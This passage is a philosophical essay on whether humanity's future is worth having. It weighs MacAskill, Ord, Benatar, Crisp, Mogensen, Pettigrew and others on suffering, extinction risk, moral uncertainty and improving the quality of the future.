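### Eutopia and anti-eutopia

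MacAskill bases his optimism more on an argument about motives than on these trends. He compares the best possible future, eutopia, with the worst, anti-eutopia. People often pursue things because they are good, but very few systematically pursue things because they are bad. It is not crazy to imagine humanity dealing with the major risks, deliberating for a long time about what is valuable and then trying to produce the best world it can. It is much harder to imagine everyone working together to produce the worst.

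MacAskill grants that anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, so he needs eutopia to be much more likely. If anti-eutopia were ten times as bad as eutopia is good, eutopia would have to be more than ten times as likely for the two together to have positive expected value. He thinks eutopia's greater likelihood outweighs anti-eutopia's greater severity, though he describes the evidence on both sides as pretty weak.

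The argument is convincing about the extremes, but futures can be very bad without anybody intending it. Farmers confine chickens to produce meat cheaply, and the chickens' suffering is a side effect. MacAskill recognises that self-interest has side effects and that people can mistake bad things for good ones. But if a society with far more power than ours caused similar side effects, the result could be terrible even if everyone in it meant well.

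In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill also worries that we could easily squander almost all the value we could achieve. If eutopia is unlikely and anti-eutopia even less likely, the future will probably fall somewhere in between. The argument about motives applies much less to these intermediate futures, because in them people mostly pursue their own interests and the outcome depends on who bears the harms.

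Ord's claim is more modest. In *The Precipice* he speaks of "potential, not prophecy", meaning that he describes what humanity could achieve without predicting that it will. This lets him avoid the charge of naive optimism, but his case still depends on the future being worth having. Humanity could also do terrible things, so Ord needs some reason to think that we are more likely to fulfil our good potential than our bad. MacAskill tries to give one.

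Benatar has an objection that would apply even if the optimists were right. For most of human history, people had children knowing that a child who needed a tooth pulled or a limb amputated would have to endure it without anaesthesia. Suppose an ancient optimist had predicted that future generations would feel nothing during surgery. Benatar asks whether that could have justified creating all the generations who would live before then. He thinks the same question arises about any technology that might one day free us from pain.

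The example works best if the earlier lives were bad overall. If most people before anaesthesia had good lives despite the risk of agonising surgery, their existence did not need to be justified by the progress of the nineteenth century. If their lives were bad, their descendants' comfort did nothing for them. On the total view, the whole history can still be good if the later gains are large enough. A parent might reasonably reply that this does not excuse giving a child a bad life. The total view and the parent could both be right, because the total view is a way of ranking outcomes, while the parent is asking what we may do to a particular person.

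### Whether good can outweigh the worst suffering

Even a steep exchange rate between good and bad assumes that enough good can outweigh any bad. Magnus Vinding objects in *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* that someone can think more happiness is good while denying that it can ever outweigh intense suffering. He says that MacAskill's discussion of population ethics never considers this possibility, and he makes the same complaint about the optimistic conclusion of chapter 9. The complaint seems fair. If no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, a future with a great many happy people and a small tortured minority could be worse than no future, and we could not rule this out by surveying average wellbeing.

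Crisp argues that this kind of pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism. He asks us to imagine an asteroid that would painlessly and permanently end all sentient life on Earth. It would prevent a great deal of happiness, but also billions of hours of agony. To avoid being misled by large numbers, he considers a single hour of torture by electric shock. He claims it is as reasonable to think that no amount of good could counterbalance that hour as to think that some amount could.

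Critics of such views, including Ord in a 2013 essay, object that these views require a sharp threshold. We can imagine a series of hours that starts with the pain of a hangnail and ends with torture, each very slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a tiny increase in intensity would have to turn a pain that pleasures can outweigh into one that they can't. Crisp replies that we know a man with a full head of hair isn't bald and a man with none is, without knowing how many hairs make the difference. But this shows only that we needn't be able to find the threshold, and it is still surprising that so much could depend on so small a change.

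Another objection is that the hour of torture could be divided into 3,600 separate seconds scattered across an enormously long and happy life, and choosing death over that life would seem a mistake. Crisp answers that the scattered seconds add up to something just as bad, and that we underrate them because we can grasp the terror and despair of torture only by imagining a longer stretch of it. He adds that most of us have never experienced torture, and even people who have been in agony find it hard to recall what it was like.

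In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and a few citizens walk away when they learn of it. Some readers may think the story supports Crisp, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, not because we believe no amount of happiness could outweigh the child's suffering. If the child lived in a distant country and the city's happiness didn't depend on the suffering, but relieving the suffering would destroy that happiness, he no longer finds it obvious that we should give up the city's happiness.

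Mogensen nonetheless shows that it is surprisingly hard to avoid a conclusion like Crisp's. He starts from two premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to a population, we make things worse overall if we also add enough lives that are slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same lives to two populations doesn't change which is better.

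The argument starts by showing that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad lives. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two thousand slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the first premise. For any number of wonderful lives, the second premise implies that enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. Since a single tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, it outweighs the wonderful ones too. Adding nobody would therefore be better than adding any number of wonderful lives and one tortured life.

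Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, which seems to make extinction desirable, and he considers where the argument might go wrong. Denying that we can always compare populations weakens the argument only a little, because it would still imply that some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any number of good ones. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup>. To keep the expected number of tortured lives under ten billion, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion.

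Rejecting the second premise is more promising. We could say that some lives are so good, perhaps because they contain deep relationships or meaning, that they make up for any number of lives that are only slightly bad. This would also help the optimist account for animals. Mogensen thinks the lives of chickens raised for meat may be at worst only slightly bad, in which case even billions of them could not outweigh the best human lives.

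Because MacAskill holds the total view, he must reject the first premise instead. If we add up wellbeing, enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. This gives him an answer to Vinding and Crisp, but the critical level view he adopts under uncertainty makes that answer harder to accept. With a critical level of 2, a tortured life at −100 counts as −102 and a life at 1 counts as −1. Just over a trillion lives at 1, all of them worth living, would then be worse than ten billion lives of agony.

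## Whether pessimism undercuts work to reduce extinction risk

Benatar thinks human extinction would be better than survival, but he does not welcome every way it could happen. He distinguishes dying-extinction, in which a species ends because nobody reproduces, from killing-extinction, in which something kills its members. He favours dying-extinction and wants people to choose it freely. According to Farsight, he rejects coercive policies to stop people having children, because ideally humanity would go extinct without infringing the rights of anyone alive.

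Benatar doesn't accept the suffering of the last generation as a reason to have children. He compares having them for that reason to a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation creates another set of sufferers to avoid being last itself. The comparison works only if existing harms later generations, as a Ponzi scheme harms its later investors, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks those generations would have good lives. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) objects that Benatar treats the final people as one group, although access to the essentials of life varies enormously around the world. The objection is fair, since a rich country could perhaps prepare for a childless old age much better than a poor one could.

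Benatar doesn't expect many people to take his advice against having children, and he predicts in his preface that procreation will "continue undeterred". He therefore also recommends paying attention to the interests of those who will exist anyway. This gives him common ground with people who want to make future lives better.

### Opposing a pandemic without regretting extinction

An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would be a killing-extinction, and Benatar has strong reasons to oppose one. It would deprive billions of people of the good things left in their lives. Leak points out that Benatar also thinks death is bad because it annihilates the person who dies.

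Suppose a pandemic killed all eight billion people alive and so prevented a trillion later lives. MacAskill would count both the deaths and the missing lives as losses. Benatar can count only the deaths as losses, and he has to count the missing lives as harms avoided. If we simply add these up, the pandemic looks like a good thing.

Benatar could reply that killing people is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome. Roberts notes that if the ranking of outcomes settles what we should do, antinatalism makes choosing extinction obligatory, so Benatar needs some such principle to avoid that conclusion. A rule against killing explains why nobody may release a deadly pathogen, but not why we should deflect an asteroid, since an asteroid violates nobody's rights.

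Benatar has a better answer in his remarks on responsibility. When he counts the descendants of a single couple, he says the couple bear only some of the responsibility for them, because each new generation decides for itself whether to have children. People who deflect an asteroid are presumably even less responsible for the births that follow. A surgeon who saves a young woman's life doesn't first ask how many children she plans to have, and Benatar can say the same goes for saving everyone at once.

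I think this makes his position stable as a view about what people should do, though it means we ought to prevent an outcome he ranks as better. Plenty of philosophers accept such conflicts. But it leaves him with much weaker reasons to reduce extinction risk than Ord has. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between them is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Benatar can't agree. He has reason to fund vaccines, which protect people who already exist, but not a remote shelter meant to keep a few thousand people alive to repopulate the planet.

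### Ord's reply and his other grounds

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord recognises that, on some approaches to population ethics, future generations give us no reason to avoid extinction. He replies that all but the most implausible of these approaches still imply that saving future generations from an irrevocable collapse of civilisation is immensely important. Most things that threaten extinction also threaten such a collapse, so he sees "not much practical difference". In Appendix B, he considers the total view, views based on average wellbeing, and person-affecting views on which adding happy people is neutral. He concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even when we allow for theories on which extinction is a matter of indifference.

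This reply addresses someone who is indifferent to extinction, but Benatar thinks extinction would be better than either collapse or recovery. He also thinks a collapse would be bad, so he might support a programme that prevents ten collapses for every extinction, but he would have to count each extinction it prevents against it.

Ord also has grounds for safeguarding humanity that don't rely on the value of additional people:

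- **The present.** A catastrophe could kill everyone alive today.
- **The past.** Earlier generations built what we inherited, and we would be failing them if we let it end with us.
- **Civilisational virtue.** Humanity's neglect of these risks shows a lack of prudence and patience that we would criticise in a person.
- **Cosmic significance.** If there is no other intelligent life, humanity may be the only part of the universe able to understand and appreciate the rest.

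Benatar accepts the first of these, and he could agree that it is reckless to gamble with billions of lives. The appeal to the past is weaker. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that our ancestors really wanted humanity to continue in a way they would have considered positive. If so, we owe them a good future, not just any future. The appeal to cosmic significance also seems to support only a good future, since it would be odd to treasure the universe's only intelligent beings for their understanding while they lived in misery.

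Michael Aird's *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* accepts Ord's conclusion but argues that the argument about collapse is overstated. Someone who is indifferent to extinction will count only the difference between how well people would live after a collapse and how well they would otherwise have lived. That difference is much smaller than the value of a whole flourishing future, and it may not be enough to put existential risk ahead of more predictable causes such as animal welfare. People who accept the procreation asymmetry may have even less reason to worry, because lives after a collapse could still be worth living. Aird also doubts that a collapse would often be irrevocable, since humanity might well die out or recover within a few thousand years.

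These objections seem right to me. The last is particularly awkward for Ord, because a collapse that ends in recovery isn't an existential catastrophe by his definition, and one that ends in extinction raises the original disagreement again.

### Uncertainty about who is right

Perhaps we don't need to settle the disagreement before acting. A common proposal is to weight each moral theory by how likely we think it is to be true, then choose the option with the highest expected value.

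Suppose, for illustration, that we have 90% credence that each future life is worth +1 and 10% credence that the pessimists are right and each is worth −1. The expected value of a life is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so survival is good in expectation. If the pessimists' value is −10 instead, the expected value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and survival is bad in expectation even though we are 90% confident that it is good.

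The size of the future, which longtermists often appeal to, affects how large the total is but not whether it is positive or negative, because both sides of the calculation grow with the population. With a trillion future lives, the first case comes to +800 billion and the second to −100 billion.

A large future population can even weaken the case for survival. Suppose that extinction would deprive each of the eight billion people alive of half a life, for a total loss of 4 billion lives. If each future life has a value of −0.1, that loss outweighs the case for extinction only if there would be fewer than 40 billion future people, or about three centuries of births at today's rate.

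Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, seem at first to have shown the opposite. They consider an action that slightly benefits the present generation but carries some risk of extinction. They find that if the future population would be large enough, we should side with the total view, however little credence we have in it. In one of their examples, humanity is expected to last another million years, with seven billion new people per century, or 70 trillion in all. Present people can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. On the total view, this saves the equivalent of 700 million lives, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The gain is about a hundred times the loss, so the sacrifice is justified if our credence in the total view is just over 1% of our credence in person-affecting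 views.

The result depends on the rival theories. On a person-affecting view, only the 7 million matters, and that number stays the same however large the future becomes. But the harm that Benatar sees in survival grows with every additional person. Greaves and Ord recognise that their argument would not work against a theory of this kind. Their example is the "Reverse Total View", on which the value of every outcome is the negative of its value on the total view, and they call it completely implausible. Benatar's view is less strange, since he doesn't think that happiness is bad, but the argument fails against it for the same reason.

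They also set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, including the version of neutrality that best withstands Broome's objections, so we can't infer from their result how much weight to give that version. They accept that giving a lot of credence to a high critical level could reverse their conclusion about extinction.

### What could −10 mean?

If the pessimistic 10% is credence in Benatar's quality-of-life argument, it raises no special difficulty about units. We can accept the total view, think there is a 10% chance that future lives will be bad, and estimate how bad they would be. This is ordinary uncertainty about the facts, combined with some uncertainty about what makes a life go well.

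If the 10% is credence in Benatar's asymmetry, we have to compare amounts of value across two moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how, or whether, this can be done. One approach is to use something both theories value equally as a common unit. The total view and Benatar's view might agree, for example, about how bad it is for an existing person to suffer. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. It is worth +20 on the total view and, if we grant that bad and neutral things add up to something bad, −40 on Benatar's. With 90% credence in the total view, the expected value is 18 − 4 = +14. If happiness falls to 44 units, the values become +4 and −40, and the expected value is 3.6 − 4 = −0.4. On this approach, a small credence in the asymmetry matters most when lives are only slightly good.

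Other philosophers rescale the theories' values to give each theory equal influence. Mogensen explains that if we do this using only the options we face, and there are just two, the stakes are equal under both theories. The −10 in the example then shrinks to −1, and survival comes out better. But the option favoured by the theory we find more likely will always come out better, so the total view can no longer outweigh its rivals when we give it only a tiny credence. Longtermists therefore can't use this method to dismiss Benatar and still rely on Greaves and Ord's result.

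Different versions of a theory might also simply assign different amounts of importance to everything. There could then be a version of pessimism on which each life is worth −1,000. Greaves and Ord suggest having very low credence in such "hysterical" theories. That seems sensible, but it leaves open whether a version on which each life is worth −10 counts as hysterical.

Mogensen notes that uncertainty also favours pessimism more generally. He knows of no plausible view on which inequality is good in itself, but several on which it is bad. Similarly, the plausible critical levels are all zero or positive. Someone who averages across these views will therefore value survival less than someone certain of the total view. For example, someone with 80% credence in the total view and 20% in a critical level of 5 should act roughly as if the level were 1.

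### Pettigrew on risk aversion

So far we have assumed that we should choose whatever is best in expectation. In a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Pettigrew asks what happens if we accept the longtermists' values but are also averse to risk. The argument is a challenge to longtermism, not a recommendation to hasten extinction. Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude and hopes readers won't redirect their donations because of the paper.

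The model compares the status quo with two imaginary charities, one that reduces the risk of extinction and one that works for a peaceful end to humanity. A unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy life. A long happy future is worth 10<sup>19</sup> units and a long miserable one −10<sup>19</sup>. By far the most likely future is a mediocre one worth 10<sup>11</sup>. Extinction within a century has a 1% probability and is worth 10<sup>4</sup>. If each charity can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, the one that reduces the risk adds about a billion units in expectation. By comparison, saving a hundred young children would add about 7,000 years of life.

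Pettigrew then applies a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. We replace the probability *p* of getting at least a certain amount of value with *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, where a *k* above 1 represents aversion to risk. Someone with a *k* of 1.5 would prefer a guarantee of seeing 36 new species of bird to a 50% chance of seeing 100, which doesn't seem unreasonable. But this moderate caution has a dramatic effect on the two extreme futures:

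| Future | Probability | Weight when *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | about 3 in 100 million |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | about 15 in 100 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it now gets about a fifth of the weight, so the charity working for extinction ranks highest.

Pettigrew argues that this applies even to people who are not cautious themselves, because we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious people whom our choices could harm. If three of eight mountaineers roped together would rather turn back than risk serious injury, the leader should probably turn back, even though the other five would go on. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.

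In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) question whether we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They add that the case for doing so is weaker for future people, because our choices affect which people will exist. The mountaineers will be the same people whether they climb or descend, but the happy and miserable futures would have different inhabitants.

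Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk is a different aim from bringing about good outcomes. One of Pettigrew's own examples helps to show why. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is averse to it, and a fair coin decides what they get:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | Ann 12, Bob 0 | Ann −8, Bob 0 |
| **Option B** | Ann 1, Bob 12 | Ann 1, Bob −8 |

Ann and Bob both prefer option A, since Ann is happy to take the gamble and Bob is glad to avoid it. But option B has the higher total however the coin lands (13 rather than 12, or −7 rather than −8). If we choose A out of respect for Ann and Bob, we aren't choosing it because it leads to a better outcome. A principle based on that kind of respect can't show that extinction would be the better prospect.

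That still leaves people who are cautious about outcomes themselves. Mogensen replies that extinction is risky too, because animals would remain, and so might civilisations elsewhere or an artificial intelligence that had wiped us out. Uncertainty about how much welfare the rest of the universe contains can also make a cautious person act more like a risk-neutral one.

For example, with a *k* of 2, a gamble with a 50% chance each of 1 and 4 units is worth only 1.75, so we should take a guaranteed 2 units instead. But if the universe already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, neither choice guarantees a particular total, and the gamble is worth 5.57 against 5.40 for the other option. Mogensen adds a very large and very uncertain background to Pettigrew's model and finds that survival is the better option even with a *k* of 21.

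The background figures are crude, as Mogensen says, and the reply works only for someone who cares about the total welfare in the universe. If you care specifically about avoiding a catastrophe that humanity causes, it is hard to see why the existence of distant aliens should make you more willing to take risks. Pettigrew's result also depends on other assumptions. With a *k* of 1.5, the charity that prevents extinction is the better choice if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as the model assumes. It also does better if both charities put enough effort into making any future that occurs a good one.

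### From survival to the quality of the future

Some longtermists now think that effort is better spent improving the future than preventing extinction. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, distinguishes population risks, which affect how many individuals will exist, from quality risks, which affect how good or bad their lives will be. Extinction is the most extreme population risk. Anthis lists arguments for and against the value of human expansion into space, gives each a subjective score and combines the scores in several ways. The total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

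Anthis warns readers not to trust such figures much, and they are better read as a summary of one informed person's judgment than as evidence. The most worrying argument on the list is that most future minds might be digital and, like farmed animals today, have no political power. A person who agrees with Anthis need not want extinction. When an estimate is this uncertain, there is good reason to preserve the chance to learn more, which extinction would permanently end. But there would be little reason to make survival the top priority.

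In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether additional work should go towards preventing extinction or towards making the future better if we survive. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) brought several of the participants together. MacAskill argued that work on better futures is far more neglected. He pointed out that the US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone has a comparable interest in how people will use the resources of other solar systems, for example. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs can tell us what avoiding extinction is worth. I agree about the figure, but MacAskill's point about neglect doesn't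 really depend on it.

Mogensen worried that improvements may not last. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo our changes to values or institutions. Work on the quality of the distant future may therefore depend on a lock-in, an event that fixes some values or institutions for a very long time. MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

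They might also disagree about how far a merely good future would fall short of the best one. MacAskill described a peaceful, flourishing civilisation that never leaves the solar system. If value increases in proportion to the number of happy people, this civilisation would achieve a tiny fraction of what humanity could by settling other star systems. A gamble with a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction would also be better than the certainty of the smaller one, which MacAskill finds hard to accept. If there is a limit to how much value additional people can add, a good future may already be close to the best, and survival matters more relative to further improvement.

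MacAskill developed the case for quality in his *Better Futures* essays later in 2025. The expected value of the future is the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. Suppose we have a 90% chance of surviving and would then achieve 20% of the best possible value. The expected value is then 18% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 20%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 36%.

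If the pessimists are right and the future would be worth −20%, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −18% to −20%, but improving the quality of the future would still raise it. Work on quality is therefore much easier to defend to someone who doubts that the future is worth having. Even Benatar could support it if it improves the lives of people who will exist anyway rather than creating more people.
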